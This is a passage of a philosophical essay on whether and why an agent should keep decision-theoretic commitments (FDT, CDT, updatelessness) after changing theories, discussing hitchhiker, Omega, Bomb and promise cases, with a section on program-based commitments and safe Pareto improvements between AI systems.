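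Another difficulty is that an agent with limited time to think may begin with almost arbitrary beliefs, which make a poor prior. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it learns unless it has a good reason not to. In their example, Omega shows the agent several flips of a biased coin, then flips it once more. Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads, and pays $100 if it lands tails and the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the flips it saw, the agent should use those flips to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to extend this to an agent that is uncertain about mathematics.

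These theorems offer someone making a promise less security than they might seem to. They concern an agent that is deciding whether to modify itself, while people usually change their decision theories because an argument persuades them. An agent could also modify itself when it is indifferent between changing and staying the same. The fairness assumption excludes the driver who leaves behind anyone who has made the great commitment, because he responds to how people decide and not only to what they do. A fine for adopting CDT would violate the assumption for the same reason.

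### Commitments written as programs

Agents whose code others can inspect have another way to make commitments. In a research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes commitments in the form of programs that can depend on each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent could submit a program that cooperates if and only if the other agent has submitted the same program.

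With the payoffs used earlier, two agents that submit this program each get 2. If one submits any other program, its opponent defects and it gets at most 1. Even a CDT agent has reason to submit the program, because its choice affects what the opponent's program does. Neither agent has to judge whether the other is sincere, because the code determines what each will do.

This advantage disappears if the code tells the agent to run whatever decision theory its owner later installs. The other agent would then learn no more from the code than from a deferring commitment. It would learn more if the program also limited what the new theory could change. For instance, the owner might let later theories alter how the agent divides gains, but not whether it cooperates with agents that run the same program. The Center raises the more speculative possibility that advanced AI systems could make their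 commitments depend on the decision theory that produced another system's commitment. They would then have to verify that theory too.

Readable programs also don't prevent commitment races. If two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify the other's commitment, both may discover too late that their demands are incompatible. If one system promised to back down in that case, the other could exploit the promise, like Alice's open mind in Chicken.

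### Safe Pareto improvements and what one would have demanded

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. One such change is *renegotiation*, in which they keep their original demands but agree on a less destructive outcome in case those demands conflict.

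In the Center's example, two agents negotiate over a successor's values. Agent A demands a 50% share. Agent B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to more than 100%, so B triggers the device. Suppose this outcome is worth −100 to each agent, while an attempted takeover without doomsday devices would be worth −10 to each.

They can both add a clause to their programs. A program with the clause behaves exactly as before if the other program lacks it. If both have it and their demands conflict, each proposes a takeover attempt without doomsday devices, and they go ahead if their proposals match. They still demand 50% and 80% and fail to agree, but each loses 10 instead of 100. The two AI systems in Kokotajlo's story could have avoided all-out war in the same way while keeping their rival standards of fairness.

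However, making conflict less damaging gives each agent a reason to demand more. B might therefore accept the clause only if A promises to demand no more than it would have without the arrangement. The Center distinguishes two precise versions of this promise. *Participation independence* requires A to make the same demand as if B had not taken part. *Foreknowledge independence* requires A to make the same demand as if it had known, before choosing, that B would not take part.

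Suppose A expects B to take part and writes a program that demands 60% whether or not B does. If A had known beforehand that B would refuse, it would have been more careful and demanded 50%. Its program satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence, so A could honestly claim to have kept its promise, and B could honestly accuse it of cheating.

Participation independence is easier to check if A has already submitted its program, because B can run the program against an opponent that refuses. Foreknowledge independence concerns how A would have *written* the program, which depends on how one imagines B's refusal. If A imagines changing only B's participation and not its character, it might conclude that it would have demanded 50%. If A treats the refusal as evidence that B is unusually willing to fight, it might conclude that it would have demanded only 40%.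 An FDT agent might also ask whether B's refusal would have come from reasoning like its own, in which case it has to imagine itself refusing too.

If B demands 45%, a demand of 60% from A leads to conflict, but 50% or 40% does not. The promise can't determine which demand A should make unless both agents use the same account of counterfactuals. Which account to use is also a matter for bargaining, because each agent will prefer one that lets it demand more.

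The Center reports that DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents would each choose a safe Pareto improvement. Their framework assumes that agents can verify exactly how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments. The Center is investigating whether *surrogate goals* could make this verification unnecessary. An agent would design its successor to care about a new goal slightly more than its original one, so that anyone threatening the successor would target the new goal instead. Other agents could then check the successor's goals without having to work out what it would have demanded. But this arguably works only if the agent adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

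## Keeping the commitment after the theory has changed

Many commitments have nothing to enforce them. Suppose the hitchhiker accepted FDT in the desert and sincerely promised to pay, but has become a CDT agent by the time she reaches the cash machine. She left no deposit, she will never need another favour, and nobody will hear what she did.

As a CDT agent, she can still agree that promising was a good idea, because it got her the lift, but that doesn't mean the promise is worth keeping. The retrospective wording establishes that her promise requires her to pay, but she still needs a reason to do what it requires.

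### Following the plan that was best

Edward McClennen argues in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that she should be *resolute*. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out, even where she would act differently without a plan. McClennen contrasts her with a *sophisticated* chooser, who predicts what she will later want and adopts only plans that she would carry out anyway. A sophisticated hitchhiker who expects to keep the money can't plan to pay, so the driver leaves her behind. McClennen thinks the later self has a reason to cooperate with the earlier one when both do better under the plan than they would by working against each other.

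The hitchhiker in the city is certainly better off than if the driver had left her. But as a CDT agent she compares paying only with keeping the $1,000. McClennen gives her a good reason not to become a CDT agent, but once she has become one, she has rejected the standard he appeals to. In *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, Bermúdez argues that making room for resoluteness also creates a conflict between using decision theory to assess choices and using it to guide them.

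In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) tries to show that she would be wrong about her reasons. He adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better if they helped each other harvest. The neighbour will help only if he expects help in return, and he can tell whether an assurance is sincere. The farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so once he has been helped, returning the help will take effort and gain him nothing. If he thinks he should always do whatever has the best consequences from then on, he knows he won't help, so he can't sincerely say that he will, and he harvests alone.

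Gauthier thinks the farmer should compare whole courses of action. The farmer would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it, but he can't choose this as a plan, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. According to Gauthier, this gives the farmer sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

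Gauthier answers the objection that a reason's weight can change, so that the plan matters most beforehand and the burden of carrying it out matters most at harvest time. He argues that the farmer would foresee this change. While giving the assurance, the farmer would know that he would later have sufficient reason to break it, so he couldn't give it sincerely.

This answer works only if the farmer can foresee what he will think. Someone who gives a sincere assurance and then unexpectedly comes to accept CDT has not tried to choose an impossible plan. In a footnote, Gauthier allows that people can reasonably change their minds after giving an assurance, and leaves such cases for another occasion. A farmer who thinks he has a 50% chance of converting before the harvest, and expects that he would then act on his new theory, can sincerely say only that he might help.

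### Useful dispositions

Gauthier had earlier defended a simpler view, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it was in one's interests. Parfit (2001) attacks this view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with a story about two men on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. A bully becomes disposed to carry out his threats, hoping to make the other man his slave. The other man can stay free only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's earlier view, it is rational for the other man to refuse and die.

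Gauthier revised his view to avoid this, and Parfit suggests a further revision. The three versions have different implications for the commitments discussed here.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if… | Paying the driver in the city | Paying Omega after tails | Refusing the coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| one reasonably expected to gain by acquiring it | rational | rational | rational |
| one has reason to believe that acquiring it did make one's life better | rational | not shown to be rational | not shown to be rational |
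| one has reason to believe that having it *now* makes one's life better | not shown to be rational | not shown to be rational | not shown to be rational |

The middle version looks attractive because it supports keeping a commitment that has done good and not one that has only done harm, but Parfit points out that a disposition can have done both good and harm. If the man's disposition to ignore threats once saved his life, acquiring it made his life better, so on this version he should still refuse the coconut. Very general commitments raise the same difficulty. If someone got out of the desert last year because she promised always to do what it would have been good to promise, the middle version would make it rational for her to pay Omega today.

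Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In an example he takes from Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make him rational when he burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Similarly, the hitchhiker could have been right to promise payment and still be irrational to pay. Parfit admits that being true to a commitment has some appeal for promises, but he sees little sense in it for threats.

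In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes the standard for judging acts from the rules people follow when choosing them, which gives a convert to CDT a more modest reason to pay. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early, than by thinking only about checkmate. The convert could likewise accept CDT as the standard and still follow a rule of keeping her commitments. This would be sensible if she tends to misjudge which breaches are harmless. The rule is harder to defend at the cash machine, where she knows exactly what she would gain by breaking it, unless breaking it once would make her more likely to break it again.

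### Stable intentions and past decisions

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that people need plans because they can't think everything through again at each moment. An intention therefore normally stands until they have a reason to reconsider it. But Bratman also denies that merely intending to do something pointless creates a reason to do it.

Bratman proposed a "no-regret condition" to explain when an intention should survive a change in what someone wants. Roughly, they should keep to their plan if they will later be glad they did and would regret having abandoned it. This gives the right result for the drinker who bought whisky for the weekend, since on Thursday he would regret having drunk it on Wednesday. It doesn't help the driver, because the day after paying him, the CDT hitchhiker will regret losing the $1,000.

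Whether she regrets paying depends on which theory she holds when she looks back. If she returns to FDT a year later, she will be glad she paid. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, treats this later viewpoint as central to commitment. He distinguishes the self who forms an intention, the self who acts on it, and a "twice-future" self who looks back on both. Someone whose decision theory keeps changing has several such later selves, who may disagree, and the last of them isn't right just because it comes last.

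Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, compares a past decision to work that one has delegated to an earlier self. If she thought the matter through properly then, she can act on her conclusion now without weighing everything again. He calls this an *exclusionary* reason, because it is a reason to leave other considerations out of account. It holds only under these conditions:

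- The earlier self was not irrational or weak-willed.
- The later self is in no better position to deliberate.
- The earlier self judged from the later self's *practical standpoint*, meaning her basic cares, concerns, values and preferences.
- The later self can expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated again in conditions as good as the original ones.

The hitchhiker may still have the same practical standpoint, because a new decision theory need not change what she cares about. But her earlier decision loses its authority if she converted because she found better arguments, since she is then in a better position to deliberate than before. It also loses its authority if she would remain a CDT agent after calm reflection, since she then can't expect to reach the same conclusion. The decision would keep its authority if she had converted during a sleepless week and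 thought she would probably change back after some rest.

Ferrero's account is therefore a good guide to when she should distrust a recent conversion, but it can't bind someone whose conversion was sound. He regards this as a strength, because someone who obeys her past decisions uncritically becomes an instrument of her past self. He allows that this can be desirable when she needs protection from a temporary lapse of reason, but he doesn't think decisions normally work this way.

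### What she owes the driver

These arguments all concern what is rational for the hitchhiker. The driver can argue more simply that she promised him $1,000 and he has kept his side of the bargain. Both facts remain true even though she has changed her mind about which choices are rational.

If a promise creates a moral obligation, she owes that obligation to him. He relied on what she said, and only he can release her. It would be strange if he lost his claim because of something she read on the way to the city. Gauthier deliberately sets this aside by writing about assurances instead of promises, because he wants to show, without appealing to morality, that keeping one's word can be rational.

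CDT is also compatible with paying, because it places no limits on what an agent may value. If the hitchhiker values keeping her word more than she values $1,000, she should pay. The usual verdict that she should keep the money assumes that she cares only about her money and her safety. Most real people who accept CDT would pay the driver, probably because they value keeping their word.

But the moral argument covers fewer cases than the others. It doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, because the agent has promised Omega nothing. Omega predicted what she would do, and nobody has a claim on her if the prediction is wrong. The marriage vow is a promise to another person, so a spouse who becomes a CDT agent is still bound by it. If both spouses convert, they can release each other and make new vows.

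### Promises to oneself

If a person who resolves to be updateless has made a promise, she has made it only to herself. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that nobody can be bound by such a promise. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who makes a promise to herself can release herself whenever she likes. An obligation that she can end at will seems to be no obligation.

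Some philosophers reply that being *able* to end an obligation is different from having ended it. Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), defends the possibility of releasing oneself. A woman who promises herself to run every morning breaks that promise if she simply stays in bed, even though she could have released herself the night before. Ferrero reports a similar view of intentions from John Broome, who thinks that rationality requires people to carry out an intention unless they repudiate it, and that repudiating it takes at least a moment's deliberate thought. On this view, a promise to oneself protects against laziness and forgetfulness but not against a considered change of theory, because someone who has rejected her old theory after thinking about it can release herself.

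Others treat a person at different times as more than one party. Paul Schofield has argued that duties to oneself are possible because a person can make claims on herself from different points in her life. A smoker might owe it to her older self to quit, and she can't release herself from that duty on her older self's behalf. This makes sense when the later self needs protection, but it is less plausible when the *earlier* self is supposed to hold the claim, because then nobody alive can ever grant a release.

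The promiser could also limit in advance her power to release herself. For example, she could promise herself to be updateless unless she has rejected the theory for a whole year, including in decisions where rejecting it cost her money. This would at least stop her from releasing herself on the spot. But she might later wonder why she can't release herself from the waiting period too. A friend who holds the promise would be a more reliable safeguard.

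Hinchman observes that it is easy to make an insincere commitment to someone else, but much harder to see how one could make one to oneself. If someone "commits" herself while intending to let herself off the first time it requires any sacrifice, she hasn't committed herself, and she isn't deceiving anyone either.

### Reinterpreting the promise

A person who doesn't want to break a promise may decide that it never covered the case at hand. One of Schmied's readers worried that resolving always to do what it would have been good to have promised might commit him to something harmful. Schmied answered that the resolution was deliberately vague, and that if it turned out to imply something crazy, he could just decide that he had never meant anything like that.

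This makes the resolution safer but may leave it with no effect. If "crazy" means "bad by the theory I now hold", then a CDT agent in the city can decide that she never meant to throw away $1,000. A driver who could foresee this would leave her in the desert. To have an effect, the resolution has to cover at least some acts that look foolish when the time comes.

Reinterpretation can still be honest, because people do say things they don't fully mean. Suppose the hitchhiker promised to pay "whatever happens", and the driver then robbed her on the way. She can fairly say that her promise didn't cover this, because its purpose was to buy a lift from someone who would treat her decently. That reason would be just as good if the price had been $10, or if another passenger had made the promise. An excuse that appeals only when the payment is large, and only to the person who owes it, is probably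 evasion.

She should also ask whether she could have told the driver about the exception when she made the promise and still got the lift. She could have said "I'll pay unless you rob me", but not "I'll pay unless I come to think that paying is pointless".

### Adopting a theory in order to escape

Under the retrospective wording, a promiser can profit by changing theories. Suppose a predictor filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem before she made the promise. If she now accepts an updateless theory that evaluates policies from a standpoint before the prediction, her promise requires her to leave the $1,000 behind. Under CDT, the promise would allow her to take both boxes, so she stands to gain $1,000 by switching.

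Parfit's discussion of Gauthier shows what would be wrong with converting for this reason. It distinguishes *epistemic* reasons for a belief, which make it likely to be true, from *practical* ones, which make it useful to hold. The $1,000 is a practical reason to believe CDT, but doesn't show that CDT is correct. Someone whose promise refers to "the theory I come to believe" presumably means the theory her best judgment supports, so she can exclude conversions made for practical reasons without changing the spirit of the promise.

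Parfit also reports Shelly Kagan's objection to Gauthier, who had argued that self-interest recommends giving up the standard theory of self-interest and believing his own. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing. Likewise, if her old theory somehow recommended that she convert, that would prove nothing about CDT.

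Few people can adopt a belief just because it would benefit them. Parfit suggests that they might need hypnosis or some other costly method. But they can choose what to read. Someone who owes money might study only the arguments for CDT and become sincerely convinced. To check herself, she could ask whether she had looked as hard for objections as for support, and whether she would have accepted the same argument if doing so had cost her $1,000.

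The promiser shouldn't take comfort from expecting to approve of the breach afterwards. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2017) describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. She could avoid this by waiting two weeks. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't prefer to have had a different one. It would be perverse for her to treat this future love as a reason not to wait. Similarly, a promiser shouldn't treat the fact that converting would make her approve of breaking her word as a reason to convert.

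### When the terms stop making sense

A promise can also become unclear because the promiser no longer believes in something the promise mentions. Suppose she promised to follow FDT, which relies on the idea of a decision procedure. She then reads MacAskill's critique, in which he argues that there is no objective fact about which procedure a physical system is running.

MacAskill's example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. The two calculators run different procedures if the sign means the same in both places, but if it means the opposite abroad, they run the same procedure and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks whether they run the same procedure depends entirely on how people interpret the display. If he is right, whether a predictor has run someone's decision procedure is also a matter of interpretation,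 and the promise seems to have lost its meaning.

She may still owe the driver something. He asked whether she would give him $1,000 in the city, and she can answer that without any theory of computation. She should look for a description of what she promised that doesn't rely on the discredited term. Someone who promised to return a friend's "lucky" coin, for example, can still return it after they stop believing in luck.

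Sometimes she won't find one. MacAskill describes a predictor who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, and who predicts people's choices from their nationality. He argues that FDT, on its most natural reading, would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Someone who promised to follow FDT may never have had a clear view about such a case, so she loses no definite guidance by giving up the concept of a decision procedure. She can honestly say that her promise doesn't cover the case, or use a default if she wrote one.

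If the term "decision procedure" has really lost its meaning for her, that should affect everything she uses it for. If she calls decision procedures a fiction when she owes money, but still expects other people to cooperate with her because they share her decision procedure, she hasn't given up the concept.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's critique includes a case called Bomb, which Schmied rewrote for clarity. A woman is the last person in the universe, and she has a happy life. A predictor who died long ago left her two transparent boxes, and she must take one. The right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that will take her hours to clean up. (In MacAskill's original, taking this box costs $100.) The left-hand box holds a real bomb that will burn her slowly to death.

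The predictor had predicted which box she would take if she saw a bomb in the left-hand one. He put a bomb there if he expected her to take the right-hand box, and otherwise put nothing there. He is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases.

| Her policy if she sees a bomb on the left | If the predictor is right | If he is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right-hand box | she sees the bomb and spends hours cleaning | the left-hand box is empty, and she takes it at no cost |
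| Take the left-hand box | the left-hand box is empty, and she takes it at no cost | she sees the bomb, takes it and burns to death |

If she could have bound herself before the prediction, she would have committed to taking the left-hand box, unless she thought burning to death was more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. People routinely accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for convenience, and this risk is a billion billion times smaller. CDT, EDT and FDT would all have favoured the commitment before the prediction. It therefore passes the test suggested earlier for a safe commitment, that every theory she takes seriously should favour it in advance.

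Now she sees the bomb. CDT and EDT agents would take the right-hand box, while an FDT agent would take the left-hand one. Schmied imagines someone who has resolved always to act as she would have bound herself to act. She weeps and reaches for the glitter bomb, but can't take it because she would hate herself for betraying her past self. She takes the left-hand box and burns to death. Schmied thinks this is easier to understand as loyalty than as a rational choice, and says it is an empirical question whether anyone could be so loyal.

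Many people reject this. Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the paper on FDT, called its recommendation "insane". MacAskill objects that it violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one that is best for her. Defenders of FDT answer that applying this principle means judging the policy only after the agent has been unlucky. A gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour may still have been right to make it. But unlike the gambler, who can no longer take back her bet, the woman can still take the right-hand box.

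Several of Schmied's readers gave other reasons for refusing. One was sure he would have committed to not dying, even if this meant cleaning up glitter. That is consistent only if he thinks death is 10²⁴ times worse than cleaning, or refuses to weigh the two at all. Another pointed out that the improbable event has happened only if she takes the left-hand box. If she takes the right-hand one, the predictor was right about her, and she has merely learned that she was less loyal than she thought.

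Another reader argued that nobody can be certain enough of a decision theory to burn to death for it. Weighing theories by their stakes supports his argument. Suppose avoiding the cleaning is worth $100 to her and burning to death is as bad as losing $10 million. Taking the left-hand box is then $100 better under FDT and $9,999,900 worse under CDT, so she should take it only if she is more than 99.999% confident in FDT.

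If she has become a CDT agent since making her resolution, she has even less reason to take the left-hand box. She no longer accepts the theory that recommends it, and nobody else is alive to whom she could owe keeping the resolution. She can release herself from it, apparently without wronging anyone.

### A limit on sacrifice

One of Schmied's readers said he would pay a few hundred dollars, or even give up a larger sum he didn't need, because his past self would have wanted him to, but he would not burn to death for that reason. He accepted that this limit would leave him worse off on average. A promiser could write such a limit into her commitment from the start. She should word it so that it means the same under any theory, for example by excluding any act she expects to kill her.

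In Bomb, the limit leaves her with only a few hours of cleaning, since the predictor will foresee that she won't take the left-hand box. The loss can be far larger in other cases. Suppose the hitchhiker's rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, and drivers' prices are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000. If she will pay any price in this range, every driver rescues her and she pays $5,000 on average, leaving her with $995,000. If she will pay at most $5,000, only half of them rescue her, at an average price of $2,500, so she can expect 0.5 × ($1,000,000 − $2,500) = $498,750. The limit therefore costs her $496,250 on average, though it never saves her more than $10,000.

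Limits on how much someone will suffer to keep a commitment are most dangerous when an opponent can choose what to threaten. If a rich AI agent is known to refuse blackmail only when refusing costs it less than $100 million, a blackmailer will threaten $150 million of damage. On Parfit's island, a man who ignores every threat except threats to his life will soon be threatened with death. So it makes sense for someone making a commitment to set a low limit on what she will suffer because of bad luck, and a much higher one on what she will suffer to resist extortion. But if she later becomes a CDT agent, she will see no point in resisting once a threat has been made, and might give in long before she reaches the limit she set.

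### Changing values and changing theories

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to release him.

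The nobleman makes his wife the one who decides, so he cannot release himself from the commitment. An agent who fears that her decision theory will change could likewise make her promise to a friend and ask the friend not to release her from it, even if she later requests it.

Pettigrew discusses a more ordinary case. Fernando can sign up now to have 10% of his pension go to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He wants to do this, but he expects to prefer giving the money to his children after he retires. Pettigrew handles such cases by taking a weighted average of the person's values at different times.

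Suppose Fernando now values the donation at 10 and the gift to his children at 4, but expects to value them at 3 and 8 when he is retired. If his present values get weight w and his later ones 1 − w, the donation is worth 3 + 7w and the gift 8 − 4w. He should sign up if w is more than 5/11, or about 45%.

This method can't settle a conflict between decision theories. The hitchhiker places the same value on her life, and on her $1,000, in the city as in the desert, so averaging her values changes nothing. Her two selves disagree about how to calculate the probability of an outcome on the supposition that she acts a certain way. Pettigrew leaves open whether to read this supposition causally or evidentially, because his own problem doesn't depend on the answer.

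The two kinds of change also differ in how the earlier self should regard them. The young nobleman wants the peasants to have the land whatever ideals he holds at fifty, and from his point of view a later change of heart would be a corruption. Someone who adopts a decision theory usually wants the correct one, because she wants to choose well. If a good argument later persuades her that she was wrong, her earlier self would have wanted to hear it. Few people would also say that they would cease to exist if they came to accept CDT.

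On the other hand, the hitchhiker is in debt to the driver, who has already saved her life in return for her promise, whereas the peasants gave the nobleman nothing for his. A good argument for CDT may show that she was wrong about rationality, but she would still owe the driver for the lift.

The friend who holds a promise about decision theory should therefore be more willing than the nobleman's wife to grant a release. If the promise benefits nobody else, he could ask for the argument that changed the promiser's mind and consider whether it would have persuaded her when she had nothing to gain from it. If so, he should probably release her from the promise.
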